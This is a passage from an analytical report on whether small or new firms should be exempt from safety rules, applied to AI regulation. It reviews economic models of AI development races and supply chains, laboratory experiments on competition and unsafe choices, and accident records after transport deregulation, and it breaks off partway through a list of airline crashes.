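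The two calculations give different answers because, without the exemption, the entrant complies in one and stays out in the other. Bradford allowed for this by arguing that a rule's cost should be based on the firm's cheapest response, which may be to close. If closing costs less than the harm it prevents, he wrote, the firm should be regulated even if that puts it out of business.

An entrant could still be worth having if its product is better or cheaper to make. In this example, that advantage has to be worth more than $2 a unit to outweigh the net harm from skipping the precaution. Customers don't consider the harm because they don't bear it. An exempt entrant whose other production costs are $1.50 a unit higher than its rivals' can still undercut them by 50 cents, since it saves $2 on the precaution. Each sale it takes from them costs society $3.50: $4 of extra harm plus $1.50 of extra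 production costs, minus the $2 saved.

Kaplow's theory of exemptions accounts for how much firms produce and whether they enter the market. An unregulated firm expands until its last unit earns almost no profit, but that unit still causes harm. Applying the rule to small firms can therefore help society partly by making them produce less or leave the market. Kaplow showed that if unregulated production is harmful enough, there should be no exemption, however high the cost of complying. Higher compliance costs also don't necessarily justify a larger exemption.

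Kaplow's model assumes a fixed price, so exempt firms enter and expand without taking sales from covered firms. The model therefore doesn't directly describe the entrant that takes 40 customers. Kaplow thought that allowing prices to change would usually make the effects on output smaller without reversing them, but could shift the balance between regulated and exempt production either way. Estimating how many customers an exempt entrant takes requires evidence, such as studies of past exemptions.

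In the model, a firm that stays small to avoid regulation can also do less harm, contrary to the usual complaint about such firms. Suppose a covered firm cuts its sales from 80,000 units to 15,000 to become exempt. Harm per unit rises from $1 to $5, but the firm's total harm falls from $80,000 to $75,000. Society could benefit if the lost output wasn't very valuable and no other exempt firm replaces it.

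In theory, taxes could avoid the need for a fixed threshold. If firms paid a tax of $5 a unit without the precaution and $1 with it, a firm would choose to comply when 5q was greater than 3q + $100,000, which is again above 50,000 units. Kaplow showed that if both taxes equaled the harm, firms could safely decide for themselves whether to be regulated. Governments rarely use such taxes, and to set them they would need to know how much harm each kind of production causes.

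### When one small seller can cause very large harm

Bradford's case for exemptions assumes that harm grows with sales. A firm that sells almost nothing then causes almost no harm, so making it comply can't prevent enough harm to justify the fixed cost of compliance. Even if small firms cause more harm per unit than large ones, as Richard Pierce argued, exempting the very smallest is still efficient as long as their total harm approaches zero along with their sales.

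It doesn't approach zero for every product. Consider a company that makes DNA to order for laboratories. Most orders are harmless, but one sent to the wrong customer could help someone start an epidemic, and a small company might be able to fill that order as easily as a large one. Suppose that each company, whatever its sales, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $1 billion disaster, and that screening customers and orders reduces the chance to 1 in 5,000.

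Screening then reduces each company's expected harm from $1 million a year to $200,000. If screening costs $100,000 plus $2 an order, a company with 1,000 orders pays $102,000 to prevent $800,000 of expected harm. The earlier calculation would have exempted this company, because at $4 a unit, screening would have prevented only $4,000 of harm. These probabilities are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values. A $100,000 precaution against a $1 billion disaster is worthwhile if it reduces the annual chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 10,000.

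The number of companies matters more here than their share of sales. If ten small companies are exempt and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one contributes to a disaster is about 1% a year. If a single large company screened and filled the same orders, the chance would be 0.02%, about fifty times lower. An exemption that encourages entry could therefore greatly increase the danger even if the exempt companies have few customers.

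Lawsuits would add little pressure. For a company with $5 million in assets to lose, screening reduces expected payments by only $4,000 a year.

A lighter rule can still make sense for some small companies. They may be unable to cause a disaster, for example because they make only short pieces of DNA that are useless for building a virus. Applying the full rule to them would impose a cost without preventing that harm. Bradford advised measuring size by whatever best tracks the benefits of regulation, which for pollution would be the amount a firm discharges.

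A law meant to prevent AI catastrophes would follow that advice by basing its threshold on what a model can do. Training compute is a rough guide to capability, and distillation makes it less reliable, but a developer's revenue is an even poorer guide to the worst harm its model could cause. Revenue is a better guide to harms that grow with use, such as bad advice to customers.

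## Mathematical models of competing AI developers

The general theory of exemptions leaves open how easily an exempt AI developer could take customers from a covered one. Several groups of researchers have built models of AI development that bear on this question, but none of them measured what real companies spend on safety.

### An entrant with a looser safety limit

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, asked how much training data a new company needs to outperform an established one. They mainly wanted to know whether newcomers can enter a market where the largest companies hold most of the data. But their model is the closest to the argument about lighter rules, because the newcomer gets in by facing a looser safety limit.

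The two players are an incumbent and an entrant. Each company has a stock of unlabelled examples and labels some with the best-performing answer and the rest with the safest answer. It then trains a model on the mixture by ridge regression, which fits a linear relationship to data while discouraging extreme estimates. A company's reputation suffers if its model's answers are, on average, further from the safest ones than a set limit, which is stricter for the incumbent. Each company therefore maximises performance within its limit, and all users choose the better-performing model.

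The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of examples with which the entrant performs at least as well as the incumbent while staying within its own limit. This number is finite even if the incumbent has unlimited data, because there are two reasons why a model falls short of the best performance:

- It has seen too few examples. More data reduces this error towards zero.
- Some of its labels are for safety, which pulls its answers away from the best-performing ones. More data doesn't help, because the model just learns the compromise more exactly.

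Suppose the incumbent has to label 10% of its examples for safety. With unlimited data, its answers end up a tenth of the way from the best-performing answer to the safest one. Performance loss is the square of this distance, so the incumbent can't reduce its loss below 1% of L without violating the safety requirement, where L is the loss of a model that always gives the safest answer. An entrant with no safety requirement labels every example for performance, so its only error comes from having too few examples. This error shrinks in proportion to N^−0.34, where N is the number of examples and the exponent comes from an earlier estimate for language models. With enough examples, the entrant's loss falls below 1% of L and it wins the users.

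A stricter limit on the incumbent makes entry easier. If the incumbent has to label 20% of its examples for safety, its loss rises to 4% of L, and the entrant needs about 59 times less data than before. Entry gets harder as the safest and best-performing answers become more alike. If they were identical, the entrant would gain nothing from its looser limit.

Real incumbents have a lot of data but not an unlimited amount. If the incumbent's dataset is small, the lack of data holds both companies back, and the entrant needs about as much as the incumbent. With a larger dataset, the incumbent also has to train more cautiously so that its model doesn't overfit to the safety labels, and this slows its progress. Over this middle range, the entrant's data requirement grows with the incumbent's dataset to the power of about 0.75:

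entrant's data ∝ (incumbent's data)^0.75

If the incumbent gets 10,000 times more data, the entrant needs only 1,000 times more to match it, because 10,000^0.75 = 1,000. An entrant that needed a million examples to match an incumbent with a million would need a billion to match one with ten billion. Beyond the middle range, extra data barely improves the incumbent's model, so the amount the entrant needs levels off.

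Jagadeesan and colleagues cautioned that the middle range is limited. Ignoring constants, their formulas imply that the range covers a 10,000-fold increase only if the incumbent labels about a tenth or less of its data for safety. If the incumbent labels a fifth, the range covers roughly a 570-fold increase.

An entrant with no safety limit is an extreme case, so they also considered one whose limit is looser than the incumbent's but still restricts it. The amount of data this entrant needs depends on the gap between the two companies' performance losses if both had unlimited data. The entrant's extra error from having limited data cannot exceed this gap. Halving the gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 when the gap is wide and by about 15 when it is narrower. The table applies their formulas to an incumbent that has unlimited data and labels 10% of it for safety. It ignores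 constants, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Share the entrant labels for safety | Gap in performance loss (% of L) | Data needed, compared with an entrant that has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.75 | About 16 times |
| 9% | 0.19 | About 6,000 times |
| 9.9% | 0.02 | About 50 million times |

In this model, an entrant gains a lot from much lighter rules but little from slightly lighter ones. If both face the same limits, no finite amount of data lets the entrant match an incumbent with unlimited data.

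Jagadeesan and colleagues assumed that the entrant faces a looser limit, partly because some laws are stricter for developers that use a lot of computing power, and partly because, they argued, the public finds more faults in heavily used models. The American state laws support the first reason only weakly, since they don't set a minimum level of safety. Public scrutiny probably accounts for more of any difference in limits today.

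They warned that easier entry reduces safety, and called this a race to the bottom. In their model, however, the incumbent never loosens its own limit, and the market becomes less safe only because users move to a less safe product. They also left open whether the entrant survives. If the entrant's success attracts as much scrutiny as the incumbent gets, the entrant's limit tightens and its advantage disappears.

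### More teams, less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system, each of which can improve its chance of winning by lowering its own safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the system. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

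A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity: at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, every team chooses the same safety level:

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut also makes the team's own system more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful.

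The result depends on μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. If μ is 10, five teams all choose complete safety, because cutting safety would rarely change who wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e equal to 1, letting each team learn its own capability reduces the winner's average safety from 0.5 to about 0.33. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, so a stronger team can take fewer precautions if it wants to stay ahead.

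Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have since modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. They reached a broadly similar conclusion about competition, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team can choose any safety level, so the model covers competition but not exemptions. A rule is easy to add, though. Suppose there are two teams, μ and e equal 1, neither team knows its capability, and a rule requires one of them to choose a safety level of at least 0.8. The other team's best choice is then about 0.69, compared with 0.5 without the rule, because its rival is slower and it can be more careful.

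| Who the rule covers | Exempt team's chance of winning | Average safety of the winning system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | – | 0.50 |
| One team | 61% | 0.73 |
| Both teams | – | 0.80 |

In this example, exempting one team reduces safety somewhat, and the exempt team usually wins. But the partial rule is much better than no rule. The exemption does more damage if it brings in a team that would otherwise have stayed out. A team with no rivals chooses complete safety, so an exempt rival would reduce average safety from 1 to 0.73.

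### When sanctions do more harm than good

The Anh Han and colleagues use evolutionary models, in which strategies spread because developers copy whoever is doing well, without having to calculate the best choice. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), developers race to complete a fixed number of steps and win a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step, while an unsafe developer skips them and advances further but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

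Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the race is short, and the prize is so large that the direct cost of safety hardly matters. Let p be the chance that an unsafe developer suffers a setback during the race. If two safe developers each earn 1 per round on average, two unsafe ones each earn 1.5 × (1 − p). Developers as a group therefore earn more by being unsafe if p is less than one third.

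An unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the whole prize unless it has a setback, so unsafe habits can spread even when they leave developers worse off on average. In a population split evenly between the two types, unsafe developers earn more as long as p is below about 78%. There are then three possible situations:

- If p is below 33%, developers choose to be unsafe and earn more on average as a result.
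- If p is between 33% and 78%, they choose to be unsafe but would all earn more if everyone were safe.
- If p is above 78%, they choose to be safe without any regulation.

Sanctions help when p is in the middle range. If p is 50%, making everyone safe raises average earnings from 0.75 to 1. At 10%, the same policy reduces them from 1.35 to 1. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and co-authors modelled safe developers that could slow down unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed, and again found that punishment could over-regulate low-risk technology. Rewards for safe developers could avoid this problem by speeding up safe development. In a later paper, Han and co-authors proposed letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety promise, and punishing only those who break it.

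In a longer race, what developers earn along the way counts for more, and safe habits can persist more easily. *To Regulate or Not* identifies conditions under which developers are more careful than is good for them as a group, so that encouraging them to take more risks would increase welfare.

But "welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. If a setback also harms people outside the industry, sanctions are worthwhile at lower risk. At a 10% risk, safe development would be better for society if the harm to outsiders from each setback were greater than about 2.3 times a developer's average share of the prize. The model therefore gives some support to lighter rules for low-risk technology, but not for a company merely because it is new.

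### A weak rule on one half of the supply chain

For many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled this arrangement in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper on 20 July 2026, as Yildirim reported in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026).

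A 2025 preprint contains the simplest version, in which safety is a single number and there are two companies, a developer and a specialist. The regulator may set a floor, or minimum safety level, for either company or both. The companies then agree how to share revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the base model, and the specialist can make it safer. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so the second unit of safety costs more than the first. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product, so buyers in this version pay for safety.

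A floor backfires if the final product is less safe than it would be with no floor. The table shows what happens if the companies share revenue equally and the numbers for cost and revenue are all 1.

| Floor | Safety the developer adds | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
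| 0.6, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4, developer only | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no floor, each company adds 0.25. The developer could save money by adding nothing, but the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the less safe product would bring in less revenue. With a floor of 0.4 on the specialist, the developer can add nothing and the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.4 alone. The developer loses a little revenue but avoids all its safety costs, so it makes slightly more profit. The specialist's profit falls by about four fifths, and the product is less safe than it was without the floor.

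In the example, a safety floor on the specialist reduces safety only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Lower floors change nothing, because the developer would rather keep the higher revenue. Floors above 0.5 raise safety, although a floor of 0.6 leaves the specialist with no profit. In this model, therefore, weak regulation is worse than none only for a range of floors, not for every modest safety law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* proves that such a range exists in the simple version of the model whenever both companies get some of the revenue. The range is wider if the developer gets a larger share.

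Safety floors for both companies can make both better off. In the last row of the table, each company's profit rises by a third and the product is twice as safe. The companies couldn't reach this result by themselves, because once the developer had paid for a safer base model, the specialist would profit from adding less safety than it had promised. The law makes that promise credible by enforcing it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

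They also simulated a version with one developer and three specialists, in which every company invests in both performance and safety. A safety floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and reduced total safety. A floor on the developer alone made all three products slightly safer. Floors on both kept this improvement and made the least safe product safer still.

When regulation backfires in the mathematical model, the unregulated party is the developer of the base model, which may be a very large incumbent. California, New York and Illinois instead regulate frontier developers and mostly leave alone the companies that build on their models. In the mathematical model, a floor on the developer alone doesn't backfire as long as the developer stays in the market, but it achieves less than floors on both. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model isn't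 a measure of any existing law and doesn't show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### A supply chain where the floor doesn't backfire

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) also modelled a developer that supplies other companies, but found no backfiring. One provider supplies a language model to at least two competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider isn't directly liable, but it can charge more for a safer model.

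The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over its fee. Each firm can pay for more safety training on its own data, and the firms then compete for customers. A firm's safety target is the amount of safety data beyond which another example would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. The firm adds enough data to bring the provider's supply up to this target, or none if the provider has already exceeded it.

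A legal floor above the target raises safety to at least the legal level, while one below it changes nothing because the firms would exceed it anyway. A floor on the provider doesn't reduce safety either. Very strict rules could still lead the firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market.

Tsoy attributed the disagreement to the backfiring model's simple quadratic costs and its lack of direct competition between downstream firms. The crucial difference seems to be how the specialist responds to a less safe base model. Without a floor, Laufer's specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so if the developer adds 0.1 less, the final product is 0.1 less safe. A floor forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, so the developer adds less. Tsoy's firms already make up any shortfall below their target, so the provider can leave work to them even without a floor, and a floor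 gives it no new reason to do so.

Which mathematical model fits better probably depends on the kind of risk. A travel agency may be able to correct a chatbot's recurring mistakes with a few thousand examples of its own. It is much less likely to be able to detect or remove the chatbot's ability to help with a cyberattack. If downstream firms can't repair the AI model they receive, they can't raise its safety to a target level, as Tsoy assumes they can. He limits his results to minor errors that become less common with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

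Tsoy's other main finding is that competition between downstream firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but moving customers between firms does not benefit the industry as a whole. If ten firms sell fairly close substitutes (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), a firm that reduces its accident costs gains four times as much as the industry does.

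More competitors don't always produce more safety. Each firm in a crowded market sells and earns less, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents. With the same degree of substitution, going from two firms to ten reduces this gain by more than half. The provider may partly make up for this by investing more, since a safer base model benefits every customer, but total investment can still fall as competition increases.

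The link between competition and safety also depends on accidents hurting firms, through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy treats all the downstream firms as alike, so his model has no little-known entrant with less reputation to lose. He also assumes that no firm can drive its rivals out of the market and that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. Several of these assumptions would fail for an exempt entrant.

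### Which links the models assume and which they derive

The table compares the models with the six-link chain: (1) the duty is costly, (2) the entrant avoids the cost, (3) buyers don't reward safety, (4) the entrant gains customers, (5) careful firms cut safety or shrink, and (6) lawmakers lower the standard.

| Model | What it assumes | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Links 1, 2 and 3 | Link 4, including how much data the entrant needs |
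| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Links 1 and 3, and that less careful teams move ahead | Lower safety by every team as rivals are added, which is link 5 without an exemption |
| Han and co-authors | Links 1 and 3, and that unsafe developers move faster | The spread of unsafe habits, unless the risk of a setback is high |
| *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* | Link 1, and a regulator that may exempt one of two partners; buyers pay for safety, contrary to link 3 | A cut in safety by the exempt partner, not by a careful rival |
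| Tsoy | Link 1; firms bear the cost of accidents, which weakens link 3 | More safety investment by competing firms than would maximise industry profit, contrary to link 5 |

None of these models includes lawmakers who respond to pressure from firms, so none tests link 6. None derives link 5 from link 2 either. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt model an entrant that faces lighter rules, but their incumbent never changes its safety limit. The developers in the two race models cut safety, but they all face the same rules. To connect links 2 and 5, a model would have to let the incumbent decide how much of its safety work to keep once an exempt rival starts taking its users.

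## Laboratory experiments on competition and safe choices

Experiments can measure how people playing for small sums respond to a careless rival, which mathematical models of races have to assume. In the experiment closest to AI development, players tended to follow a rival's unsafe choice. Other experiments suggest that competition alone has a small and variable effect on behaviour, and that a minimum standard for every seller can have a much larger effect.

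### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The game was based on earlier evolutionary models of AI races. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

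Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

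| Maximum risk | Points if both are always Safe | Points if both are always Unsafe | Points for always Unsafe against always Safe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn about eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe. Yet participants in that group chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that the player with even a slight lead wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once would beat an always-Safe rival by half a step, with a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

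Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

They added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often. But the three groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant in the main analysis of 338 participants, which adjusted for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

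### Following a rival's unsafe choice

The more interesting findings came from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing that the planned comparisons had failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest version of the analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.61). For example, a player with a 50% chance of switching after a rival's Safe move would have had about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

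The effect looks weaker when the researchers fit a model to the same data that gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. The coefficient falls to 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times higher, and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some pairs may have settled into unsafe play early and stayed there, so that their choices matched without either player responding to the other's latest move. Fernández Domingos and Han cautioned that their estimates don't isolate the causal effect of one move on the next. An experimenter could isolate it by secretly replacing the rival with a computer that chose its moves at random, although many economists object to deceiving participants.

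Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and again found that the rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe play. It accounted for 48% of the total influence that their statistical model assigned to five factors, including risk level and race position. The reanalysis used the same participants and both of the original researchers worked on it, so it isn't a replication. It also sorted participants into rough groups. Half started aggressively and tended to respond in kind to a rival's moves, while 39% started cautiously.

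Pham and colleagues also had AI language models play the game, but the models are poor substitutes for people. Over the first five rounds, the human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the averages for seven models ranged from 17% to 83%. The models also differed in whether they responded mainly to the rival's moves, the level of risk or their position in the race.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the original paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averaged over these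 situations showed no clear sign that leaders played more safely.

Pham and colleagues found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The rules of the game guarantee a difference in this direction, because each Unsafe choice adds half a step and the player who chose Unsafe more often always wins unless there is a tie. The result therefore isn't evidence that carelessness wins in real markets, where an accident or a lost reputation can stop a company before it gets ahead.

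The experiment supports part of link 5 in the argument about lighter rules, the claim that careful firms cut safety when careless rivals gain on them. But both players had the same choices and faced the same maximum risk, so the rival's carelessness did not result from an exemption. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it. People might be more careful if their choices could injure strangers, or less careful because someone else would bear the harm.

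A game like this also differs greatly from the situation inside a company. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race. They decided alone, within two minutes, and never learned who their rival was. An AI developer has safety staff, lawyers and investors, who may slow down an impulsive response to a competitor. They may also make the response stronger, since investors can lose billions if a rival gets ahead.

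### Does competition make people behave worse?

A result from one game may depend on details that the researchers could easily have chosen differently. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much such choices matter. They asked independent research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 people in total. They randomly assigned each person to an experiment and to either compete or not.

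In one design, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and received 10p for each correct answer they claimed. In the competitive version, anyone who reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent received another 70p. Researchers measured bad behaviour by how much people exaggerated their scores. In another design, the competitive version offered £10 to whoever in a group of 25 did best at a computer task. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. Unlike exaggerating in the first design, giving less couldn't help anyone win, because the contest was already over.

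Across all the designs, competition made behaviour worse by an average of about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Excluding the four designs in which more people dropped out of one version than the other lowers the estimate to about 0.07.

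Results varied widely between designs. By the project's strict standard, competition worsened behaviour in four designs and improved it in one. Huber and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen design could plausibly show anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial effect of 0.31. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect on average, although an effect is also harder to detect with fewer experiments. Designs in which bad behaviour helped people win did not differ clearly from the rest, but there were too few to rule out a difference.

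These experiments measured lying and generosity, not precautions against accidents, so their average can't be applied directly to safety. But they are a reason not to rely heavily on the AI race experiment, which tested a single design whose prize rewards even a tiny lead. Players might act much more safely if they shared the prize in proportion to their progress.

### Sellers whose quality buyers cannot judge

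The race game has no customers, so it can't show whether buyers reward safety. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) studied sellers, such as car mechanics, who know more than their buyers about what the buyers need. AI customers can be in a similar position, because they may not know how much testing a model needs before it is safe to use.

In the experiment, 936 students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to need a major or a minor repair, but didn't know which. A repair that fixed the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and a major one cost 6, so a seller could save 4 points by giving a minor repair to someone who needed a major one. Dulleck and colleagues called this undertreatment.

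Four conditions varied across groups. Sellers in some groups had "liability", meaning the computer prevented undertreatment, which is closer to a perfectly enforced minimum standard than to the threat of a lawsuit. Buyers in some groups could choose among all four sellers by price, while others could trade only with one assigned at random. In some groups buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and in some the sellers had to charge for the repair they actually carried out. The table leaves out the groups with this last rule.

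| Minimum standard | Choice of seller | Buyers recognise sellers | Share of buyers who traded | Undertreatment, among buyers needing a major repair | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 45% | 53% | 7.1 |
| No | No | Yes | 63% | 56% | 7.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 73% | 73% | 5.4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 85% | 64% | 5.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 82% | 0% | 7.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 99% | 0% | 5.4 |

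Without a minimum standard, competition lowered prices and increased trade, but buyers were no more likely to get the repair they needed. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73% with competition, though the difference was not statistically significant. When sellers had to charge for the repair they had actually done, undertreatment fell from 60% to 53%. Sellers undertreated buyers more often when the price of a major repair was lower, which fits Kranton's argument that price competition can leave too little reward for quality.

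When every seller had to meet a minimum standard, competition lowered prices by about 30% and buyers always got an adequate repair. This supports equal rules, but the computer enforced the standard perfectly and at no cost. Sellers' average profit also fell to 1.2 points a round, less than the 1.6 points they would have received for not trading. In a real market, some of them would probably have left, and prices might then have risen.

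Reputation did little by itself, perhaps because buyers knew only their own history with a seller and didn't always find out when they had been cheated. It helped more when combined with honest billing and a choice of sellers. Undertreatment was then 36%, compared with 60% under honest billing alone. Dulleck and colleagues contrasted their results with experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which buyers always discovered poor quality. In those experiments, reputation made markets work better, and competition improved them further. Competition seems more likely to protect quality when customers can tell which sellers have served them poorly.

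Cheating also hurt honest sellers. In groups without a minimum standard, a choice of sellers or any way to recognise them, buyers traded in the next round 57% of the time just after an adequate repair, but only 32% of the time after undertreatment. Since these buyers couldn't avoid the seller who had cheated them, they avoided the market, as in Akerlof's account of used cars. However, 27% of sellers in the groups with none of the four protections gave the appropriate repair in every round, even though cheating would have earned them more.

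### What an experiment on exemptions could test

Dulleck and colleagues applied the minimum standard to every seller in a market or to none. If they had exempted one seller in four, each covered seller would have spent an average of 4 points per repair, while the exempt seller could have chosen to do only minor repairs and spent 2. If covered sellers charged 5 points for any repair, the exempt seller could have charged 4 and made twice as much profit per customer.

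Buyers who knew which seller was exempt should avoid it, because they could expect to gain only 1 point from it, compared with 5 from a covered seller. Half of the exempt seller's repairs would be worth the full 10 points and the other half nothing. Buyers who didn't know might simply choose the lowest price. In the competitive groups without any of the other three protections, buyers made 68% of their purchases from a seller with the lowest price for a major repair.

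That experiment could show whether an exempt seller gains customers, but not whether covered sellers become less careful, because the computer would enforce the standard on them. The race game could test this if one player could choose Unsafe in, for example, at most four rounds, while the other had no limit. Researchers could then compare how often the restricted player chose Unsafe against an unrestricted rival and against one with the same limit. If restricted players chose it more often against an unrestricted rival, the exemption would have made them less careful.

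## Accident records after entry was opened in transport

Accident records from airlines, trucking and taxis show what happened to safety when governments let new firms into these markets. The records can be used to test separately whether new firms are less safe than established ones, whether established firms become less safe, and whether the market as a whole does. However, the newer kind of firm had lighter safety duties in only two of these cases.

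| Case | Entry | Safety duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US jet airlines after 1978 | Opened | The same for new and established airlines | Fewer inspectors per airline at first; closer oversight after 1996 |
| US commuter airlines | Opened further | Lighter than for large airlines; tightened in 1978 and 1995 | Stretched by the growing number of airlines |
| US trucking after 1980 | Opened | The same for new and established carriers; tightened in the 1980s | More roadside inspections; special monitoring of new carriers from 2003 |
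| Ride-hailing from about 2012 | Opened | Often lighter than for taxis | Companies carry out many of the checks on drivers |

### The risk of death on new airlines

Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out those controls but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of safety. A new jet airline had to meet the same safety requirements as an old one.

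*Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) compared the risk of death per flight on established and new airlines. It counted each fatal accident as the share of passengers killed, so a crash that killed half the passengers counted as 0.5, and divided the total by the number of flights. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on airline safety, reports the resulting estimates for 1979–86 as 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. These figures make the new airlines almost 14 times as dangerous, although the abstract of *Airline Safety* gives the ratio as 12.

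Very few crashes lie behind the comparison. Higgins (1987), in *Airline Safety: A Comparative Analysis*, an earlier master's thesis that Barnett supervised, lists five fatal accidents on established airlines in those years and three on new ones:

- An Air Florida jet crashed on take-off in January 1982, killing 70 of its 74 passengers.
- A World Airways jet crashed on landing in the same month, killing 2 of 196.
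- A Midwest Express jet crashed on take-off in September 1985, killing all 31.

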